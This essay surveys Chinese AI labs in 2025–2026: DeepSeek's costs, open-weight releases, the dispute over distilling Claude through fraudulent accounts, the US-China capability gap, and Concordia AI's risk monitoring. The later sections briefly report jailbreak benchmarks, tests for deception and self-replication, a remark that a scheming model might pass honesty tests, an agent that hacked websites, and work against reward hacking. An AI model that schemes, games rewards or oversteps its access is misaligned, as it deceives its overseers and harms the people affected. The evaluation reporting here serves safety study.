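American technology shares fell on 27 January 2025, a drop that Bishop thought overblown. DeepSeek had released its V3 model in Christmas week, and R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, on 20 January.

On 3 January, Xu reported in the free opening of Interconnected's *DeepSeek's Three Idiosyncratic Advantages* that V3 rivalled leading American models on several benchmarks and had cost roughly $6 million in chip time. DeepSeek had used 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had modified to comply with the export controls. Meta had used 16,000 better chips for a comparable model, at 11 times the cost. By the time the $6 million figure alarmed investors, it had been free to read in English for more than three weeks.

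The rest of the post was for subscribers, but ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek's Edge* reprinted much of it. Xu's explanation began with DeepSeek's funding from a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which meant the company's researchers did not have to compete with a sales team for chips. DeepSeek also ran its own data centre, and its engineers knew exactly how the hardware worked. These two advantages produced a third, skill at getting more out of limited hardware. For example, the engineers stored many numbers at lower precision to save memory. They also wrote their own code for moving data between chips, because links between servers are slower than links inside them and chips can waste time waiting for data.

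In the same issue, ChinaTalk published Nathan Lambert's analysis of the $6 million figure, which left out experiments, staff and chip purchases. Lambert estimated DeepSeek's real costs at closer to $500 million a year, or even more than $1 billion.

On 12 January Xu tested Mark Zuckerberg's claim that Chinese models are censored. He asked models from DeepSeek and Alibaba about 1989 and Xi Jinping on his own laptop, on the companies' websites, and on Nebius. On the laptop, both models answered both questions. DeepSeek's website refused both, while Alibaba's answered the first but returned an error on the second. Xu concluded that censorship happens in the cloud, and that Western companies should run the models themselves or use another provider, "like Nebius". He bought his Nebius shares some time after the autumn of 2024, so it is unclear whether he owned them when he wrote this.

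One of Xu's results counts against the conclusion. DeepSeek's model still refused to answer the question about 1989 when it ran on Nebius, whose data centres were in Finland and France, and it answered the one about Xi in the style of a Xinhua announcement. No Chinese cloud was involved, so at least some of the censorship was probably in the model itself. Xu said that he had done the test in less than an hour while watching a newborn, and that others should do it more rigorously.

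Peng wrote about DeepSeek's R1 on 23 January, three days after its release and four days before the crash. He presented it and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 as evidence that Chinese labs were closing the gap with OpenAI's o1.

ChinaTalk covered DeepSeek before either Xu or Peng. In the second half of 2024, its article *Deepseek* called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch" and translated a long interview that the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had given that July. Liang said his problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. He estimated that Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result, and said nobody on the team behind his V2 model had returned from overseas.

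Liang had given only two interviews, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. On the day of the crash, Peng published a translation of the earlier one, from May 2023, when DeepSeek was new. In another English version, Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), Liang explains that High-Flyer set up a separate company because the models had no direct connection with finance. Peng's translation gave readers evidence that DeepSeek had research ambitions before it became famous. The later interview, in ChinaTalk, was more useful for understanding the models because DeepSeek's main technical advances had begun by then.

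A year later, Xu still believed in the first of DeepSeek's advantages. He wrote in Interconnected's *No Business Model* that a lab which takes venture capital must eventually commercialise on a large scale, and that DeepSeek was free of this pressure. Three months later, Tencent and Alibaba were negotiating to invest in DeepSeek at a valuation above $20 billion, according to a news item listed in ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026). By Xu's reasoning, such a deal would put the advantage at risk.

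### Why Chinese labs give models away

It is easy to assume that Chinese labs publish their models because Beijing wants them to. Xu thinks this gets the history backwards. In *Chinese Open Source: A Definitive History*, published on Interconnected in March 2026, he traces the practice to software engineers who had problems to solve. (Open-source software is code that anyone may read, change and reuse.)

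His account starts in 2008 at Alibaba, whose shopping site was outgrowing its increasingly expensive IBM servers and Oracle databases. Over five years the company replaced them with cheap standard servers and its own version of a free database, and other companies followed. By 2018 China had the second-largest group of users on GitHub, and a volunteer society called Kaiyuanshe was teaching programmers the conventions of international projects, such as how to submit a change or review someone else's code. In 2019 a programmer set up a GitHub page to protest against working from nine to nine, six days a week, and more than 200,000 people endorsed it within weeks. The government had never managed to block GitHub for long, because the country's programmers could not work without it.

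Huawei came late to open source. In May 2019 Washington blacklisted the company, which cut it off from Google's version of Android and from American chips. Huawei responded by publishing its own operating systems, a database and tools for building AI, hoping other developers would adopt them. The state came later still. "The bureaucrats followed the code and the community", Xu writes, "not the other way around." The term "open source" did not appear in China's big industrial plan of 2015, but it appeared 27 times in a 2021 plan from the industry ministry.

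DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allowed any use and followed it with a week of further code releases. Xu recognised this as a standard open-source launch. He thinks the labs' motives are partly commercial, because growth at home is slow and a free model lets the many foreign customers who distrust Chinese brands judge the technology for themselves. Pride is also a motive, because Chinese developers are tired of hearing that everything they make is copied. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, put more weight on pride. In the interview that ChinaTalk translated, he called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that it earned his company respect.

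Xu acknowledges that he took part in this history. He worked for PingCAP and GitHub and advised another of the start-ups he praises. His chronology supports his argument less well for AI than for software. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, two years after the ministry's plan, so the AI labs developed when open source already had official approval.

Approval does not oblige the companies to release open models, however, and they have made different choices. In July 2026 Xu called ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, the one Chinese company that consistently released closed models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November that year, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* About ten days later Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max but kept its weights private, as Bloomberg (2026) reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in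 Riposte to US Rivals*.

Xi had praised open source in Shanghai only four months before. Alibaba would probably not have withheld its flagship if Beijing had ordered companies to publish their best models. Size alone doesn't explain which models stay closed, since DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and Moonshot's even larger Kimi K3 are both open-weight. The companies' businesses explain more. Alibaba can sell access through its large cloud service, while Moonshot is a start-up that needs developers abroad to notice it.

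Moonshot also wants revenue. Later in 2026, Xu wrote about a new licence for Kimi in an Interconnected post titled "Openness and Revenue at Once", and warned that the revenue would make the company easier for Washington to regulate. Peng had asked in March whether the resignation at Qwen put China's open-source moment at risk. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, but this is only weak evidence of that risk because it had kept earlier Max models closed too.

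### The dispute over distillation

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another start-up, MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and using the results to improve their own models. Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, is common and often harmless. The dispute is about adversarial distillation, where a company distills a rival's model in breach of the rival's terms of use.

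Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a critical account from Shanghai, describes Washington's response to the complaint. In April a White House memo described distillation as "deliberate, industrial-scale", a House committee advanced a bill against the theft of AI models, and the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter abroad. The paper alleges a double standard, noting that the American company Cursor built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had published that model for others to build on, while Anthropic had not offered Claude's answers as training material.

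Xu took almost four months to respond and visited the three accused labs in the meantime. In *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, published on Interconnected in June, he argued that the labs distill because they are short of data. They most want a record of a good model's step-by-step reasoning, which they can use to teach their own models skills such as coding. American labs can buy similar material from companies that pay engineers and consultants to produce it. China has no such industry, and one team told Xu it had tried local suppliers and found the quality poor.

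Xu therefore distinguished independent labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have few other sources of good data, from labs inside large companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi, which can use data from the rest of the business. A crackdown would hurt the independent labs for a while and the others much less. In time a Chinese data industry would fill the gap, a task he considers far easier than building the machines that make advanced chips.

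The argument is weakest on the kind of data that the large companies have. ByteDance has an enormous amount of video and Xiaomi has data on how people use its devices, but neither is a record of careful reasoning, which Xu says the distillers want. A lab inside a rich company might therefore want Claude's answers for the same reason as a poor lab.

In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Xu had allowed for the possibility that big companies distilled too. He had written only that Anthropic had not caught them and that they needed distillation less. The advisory does not show how much Alibaba's models depend on distillation, but it weakens his explanation of why Anthropic had named only those three labs.

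People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation matters. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), an unnamed American official said Washington saw it as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and compute, told TIME that he would expect a bigger gap without distillation. If he is right, a crackdown could set Chinese labs back further than Xu expects, at least until they find other data.

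Lambert's view is closer to Xu's. According to the Fudan authors, he thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for most of what people now call distillation, because labs use the output of strong models as raw material for training. But he is not an independent check on Xu, since the two toured the Chinese labs together and co-wrote an op-ed, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, which they published themselves after several outlets turned it down.

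Xu also suggested, half seriously, that Washington might do better to let some distillation continue, because a student model "can never be more capable than the teacher model". He partly retracted this in the next sentence, saying that hardworking people can make the student better than the teacher. Experiments also contradict his original claim. In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Tommaso Furlanello and colleagues trained networks to imitate teachers of the same size, and the students outperformed them on image and language tasks. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 then performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far above its teacher, because it could draw on what it had already learned.

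A Chinese lab that distils Claude is in a similar position. It trains a model on Claude's answers after the model has already learned from a lot of other text, and it can then train it further on problems whose answers a computer can check. Nothing in this process limits the model to Claude's level, so allowing distillation would be a poor way to keep China behind.

### Whether the gap widened

Xu (2024) made a forecast in the title of *The US-China AI Gap Widens in 2026*. The subtitle links it to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which he said would turn the "chip war" into a "cloud war", but only subscribers can read the argument itself. By January 2026 he saw a close contest, and in *The AI Competition as a Football Game*, Xu (2026) had the United States leading 29 to 25 at half-time.

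Most of the evidence from 2026 goes against the forecast. Stanford's AI Index, quoted by Futurism, found that the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead on a ranking of overall quality in March, and that the lead had stayed in single digits for a year. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) after the release of Kimi K3 in July, though it also expected new American models to restore some of that lead. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported Bloomberg's finding in August that the top American systems were still ahead, but by a shrinking margin.

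Two later estimates give the gap in months. On 3 December Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October the research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer delay in cybersecurity. Both compare open-weight models with closed ones, so neither directly measures the gap between China and America. That gap could be smaller, because a closed Chinese model might be closer to the best models, or larger, because American labs have stronger models that they have not released.

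OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and R1 appeared about four months later. Three months is a slightly smaller gap than that. Epoch's gap of six to seven months is wider, but it covers a single skill and has no matching figure for 2024. For the general ability of publicly available models, Xu's forecast was wrong.

Xu is willing to criticize his own work. In the 2025 letter he reviewed three investment themes he had recommended for that year, found that he had been right about one, and called the result "a failing grade on any exam". His mistake about the gap may have come from overestimating America's ability to keep its advantages to itself. If smuggled chips and distillation helped Chinese labs as much as Anthropic says, Blackwell may have been as valuable as Xu thought, but some of the benefit went to China.

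## Concordia AI's safety newsletter and what visitors saw in the labs

Bishop, Ding, Xu and Peng cover AI safety as one subject among many. Concordia AI, led by Brian Tse, works on it full time, and its newsletter, AI Safety in China, covers little else. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad now write most issues. They mainly follow official documents and expert opinion, so readers can learn what Chinese institutions consider dangerous but not much about what engineers do about it. Xu and other foreign writers gathered better evidence on the engineers when they toured the leading labs in spring 2026.

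### Reporting on a field from inside it

Besides reporting on AI safety, Concordia advises on it, tests models, and worked with Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, to write a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI. In the first round of tests against the framework, researchers examined models for seven dangers, including deception, self-replication, collusion between models and help with cyberattacks, and proposed "yellow lines" and "red lines" as warning levels. An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added ways to reduce the risks.

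In July 2026 Concordia held a forum at WAIC, with speakers including the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab. The newsletter then published the main points. Shanghai AI Lab is a partner of Concordia as well as a subject of its newsletter. Such ties give Concordia access and expertise that a foreign newsletter lacks, but they also give its staff reasons to stay on good terms with the people they write about. The staff probably also look harder for signs that China takes safety seriously, because the case for international cooperation depends on it.

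Tse has put that case to foreigners himself. In *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he described the tests China requires before a company can launch a consumer AI product. According to the show's introduction, they are stronger than any American requirement, though roughly on par with what the leading American companies do anyway. It concludes that such facts should "give us pause before assuming the worst about Chinese intentions".

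Concordia calls itself a social enterprise, and independent safety work in China has few donors. In October 2026 ChinaTalk published Nick Corvino's "China's AI Safety Money Problem", whose subtitle begins "Philanthropy is weak. The state is strong." EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) adds that national donation figures do not show how much reaches independent researchers. Offending the state would be risky for an organisation in that position, so Concordia may criticise official policy more gently than companies' models. The amount of research seems to be growing. Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025, though two months are weak evidence of a trend.

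### How Concordia scores risk

Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform began in 2025 with models from 15 Chinese and Western developers. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the first report. For each kind of danger, the platform gives each model a Capability Score for how well it performs relevant tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw. It also gives a Safety Score for how well the model refuses harmful requests, resists manipulation and answers truthfully. The Risk Index combines the two, so it is highest for models with a high Capability Score and a low Safety Score.

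Many of the tests are public benchmarks. One of them, StrongReject, uses 31 ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Only 40 percent of models scored above 80, and only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently. On a test of dangerous biology questions, 35 percent of models refused fewer than a fifth of the harmful requests.

Over the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest Risk Index rose by 50 percent for loss-of-control risk, 38 percent for biological risks, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemical risks. The index used here is the highest score so far, so it can't fall, and a single high-risk model can raise it. The typical model may have changed much less. In three of the four areas, models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax became riskier and then safer again, while xAI's Grok got sharply worse on loss of control.

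The 2026 reports contained worse news. In May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, so some of the increase may come from new tests or a new scale.

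Loss of control is also the hardest of these dangers to measure. In the first report, Concordia treated honesty as an early warning sign, because people will struggle to supervise a model that misstates its abilities or intentions. On MASK, a test of honesty, only four models scored above 80, and 30 percent scored below 50. But a model can fail such a test just by following an instruction to lie, and a scheming model might pass.

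Chinese companies do not come out well in the results, which is some evidence of Concordia's independence. The platform has since grown to 47 models and added manipulation as a fifth risk. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, OpenAI and Anthropic lead its rankings on both capability and safety. Without those two, most of the difference between the American and Chinese companies disappears. Adam Gleave of the safety group FAR.AI found a similar order when he tested how easily models could be jailbroken: OpenAI's and Anthropic's were the hardest, Google's and xAI's were easier, and Chinese companies' were the easiest. Concordia publishes its rankings in both Chinese and English.

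### A run of official warnings

A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* said Xi's speech at WAIC in July 2026 contained his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. The contributor was not sure that Chinese leaders worry about what foreign safety researchers call alignment, or getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend.

More detailed warnings followed, and AI Safety in China covered them in its regular briefs. Brief #28, on 10 September, reported that China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and the use of AI in biology. Four days later, the government presented the third version of the national safety framework at the opening of a cybersecurity week in Jinan, as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reported. Brief #29 led with the new framework.

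TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, developed the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) with companies and research institutes, under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework warns in its preface that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development, as models learn to improve themselves, and that its speed and direction might exceed human foresight and control. One of the framework's five principles is about preventing loss of control, and an appendix covers the risks of AI agents.

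The same document, which is guidance rather than law, calls promoting innovation the first priority. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, had already found growing worry about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the second version. They read that text as a sign of what technical experts and policy advisers think, though these people do not necessarily speak for the leadership.

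Earlier issues of the newsletter show how officials and their advisers rank AI risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* covered a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged loss-of-control risk from human-level AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* described a 90-page TC260 report on AI agents. Most of the 11 threats in that report are everyday ones, such as leaked data or an agent using tools without permission, but it also recommends limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

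The newsletter also followed the talks between China and the United States. In May it called Chinese experts "cautiously optimistic" about a new AI dialogue. Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) reports that after Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced further meetings on "super intelligence" and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither government agreed to slow down, and China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering".

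After another meeting in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's short account of the meeting adds little detail. In the same week, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view, and it did not call for slowing down.

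On 30 September Wagner published an essay titled "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?" It drew 35 likes, more than any other post since May, while the two updates on the risk monitor drew six and four. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can no longer enforce safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported on an evaluation in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu (now called Z.ai), was a few months behind the best American models on capability but far behind on safety.

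Chinese officials let the company publish it anyway. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* infers that they did not consider the risk unacceptable, and says China gains because people around the world build on its technology and may think better of the country. In Brief #31, on 29 October, Wagner and Lindblad wrote that China's new controls on its AI exports were not the end of open-weight models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro six days later.

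The documents show that people at several levels of the Chinese state treat loss of control as a real risk. They are much less clear about what a company must do about it. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* explains that a company must be on a government list before it can launch an AI product to the public. More than 6,000 companies are on the list, and vendors sell help with the paperwork. Inspectors are very unlikely to have searched thousands of products for signs of deception or escape. The required tests apply to consumer products, so a lab could run a powerful model internally without having to test it.

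### Nine days in the labs

From 26 April to 4 May 2026, Caithrin Rintoul of SAIL Media took a group of American and British writers and researchers to about a dozen Chinese AI companies in four cities. The group included Xu, Lambert, Afra Wang of Concurrent, and Alex Colville, who was still writing for Lingua Sinica. They visited DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud and Xiaomi, among others.

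In his account on Interconnected, Xu described researchers in their mid-twenties, many of them doctoral students on internships of a year or two with full access to data and chips. He found no "philosopher kings", his name for the Western researchers who debate AI's effects on podcasts and lobby politicians. Several people at different labs defined human-level AI as the point "when the AI can replace me". The prospect seemed to excite them. They agreed that AI should be safe, but they thought ensuring that was the government's job.

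Xu attributes this to the political system. A worried researcher in a democracy can campaign or talk to lawmakers, while a junior researcher in China cannot, and so has little reason to spend time on the question. Age and rank may also explain part of it, because Xu was comparing interns with some of the most outspoken people in the Western industry, and many junior engineers in California do not lobby anyone either.

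Colville reached a different conclusion in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*. Technicians at Moonshot told him that AI safety research was "overrated" and that a company so short of compute had little need to study the dangers of superintelligence. But he also met engineers who struggled daily to keep AI agents under control. One developer said the main problem was stopping the company's agent from hacking websites. That developer's team had written its own safety framework, drawing on work by METR. Engineers had been working on such problems for months before the regulator published its opinions on agents.

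Colville concluded that companies, not the state, lead on AI safety in practice. This is compatible with what Xu heard if the two men meant different things by safety. A company has to fix an agent that breaks into websites because the product is faulty, whatever its staff think about the future of humanity. The researchers left larger social questions to the government. Neither account suggests that anyone in the labs was preparing for a model far more capable than the ones they had. Colville wondered how well senior academics who speak publicly about human-level AI, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao, represent the companies building AI. A newsletter that relies on expert opinion may also represent those companies poorly.

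The visitors could not check much of what they heard. They met only a few people at each company, and Xu blended the remarks into composites without naming the labs. He wrote that nobody challenged the hosts about smuggled chips because the group did not want to be "naughty guests". Colville warned that his sources were doing their best to make a good impression. The *Beijing News* quoted an anonymous source who called the trip "a good opportunity to spread the influence" of Chinese models abroad and claimed to be ahead of the visitors in technical practice. Still, the remark that safety research is overrated is probably sincere, because people seeking good publicity would hardly have planned to say it.

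After the trip, the newsletter Understanding AI concluded that compute shortages were holding Chinese AI back, and cited an estimate that OpenAI alone had about as much compute as China's whole AI industry. Exponential View, another newsletter with a writer on the trip, concluded that American sanctions had created their own toughest competition by forcing the labs to become efficient. Both can be true. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Alvin Wang Graylin described the shortage as "a managed condition rather than a crisis", which the labs handle partly by using more of their engineers' time.

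### What the labs did next

On 13 September, four months after the tour, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu reflected on his work in a blog post. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes a model run fast on a chip, and he predicted that AI would match him at this within a year. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translated parts of the post for ChinaTalk. Liu mourned the loss of his craft, whereas the researchers Xu met had been cheerful about being replaced. Liu kept working because other companies would build the same models if he stopped.

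Liu expected society to become either communist, with plenty for everyone, or like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few companies own nearly everything. He feared that Anthropic would bring about the second outcome, and compared its control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Chinese readers overwhelmingly supported his post, and DeepSeek neither endorsed it nor asked him to remove it.

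The post makes Xu's description of the researchers look too simple, but it does not show that Liu agreed with Western safety researchers. He worried about who would control AI rather than about AI escaping control. His remedy was to give everyone the most advanced models openly and cheaply, which many people who worry about misuse consider dangerous in itself. Some company leaders were also thinking further ahead than the Moonshot technicians had been in May. By November, according to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

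The companies' actions are better evidence than their employees' opinions. During the tour, Colville could not find out whether a Chinese lab would publish a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. Zhipu gave a partial answer in August, when it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, according to Axios. It had judged the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted time to test and strengthen its safeguards. Two weeks is enough to fix some problems, but Zhipu still planned to release the weights.

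Brief #30, on 15 October, covered a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing it. A safety department matters if it can delay a launch, but outsiders have little means of finding out whether it can. When the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against catastrophic AI risks, surveyed nine companies for its summer safety index, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not reply. Neither did xAI or the French company Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers relied mostly on published material, so a company that does safety work without publishing it would get a low grade. Companies that do publish can also weaken their commitments, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged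 Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause.

Moonshot, where technicians had called safety research overrated, took the most concrete step. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Concordia AI summed up in Brief #31 as "Kimi curbs cyber offense". This approach suits an open-weight model because users have no filter to switch off, though anyone who downloads the weights can still try to train the missing skills back in.
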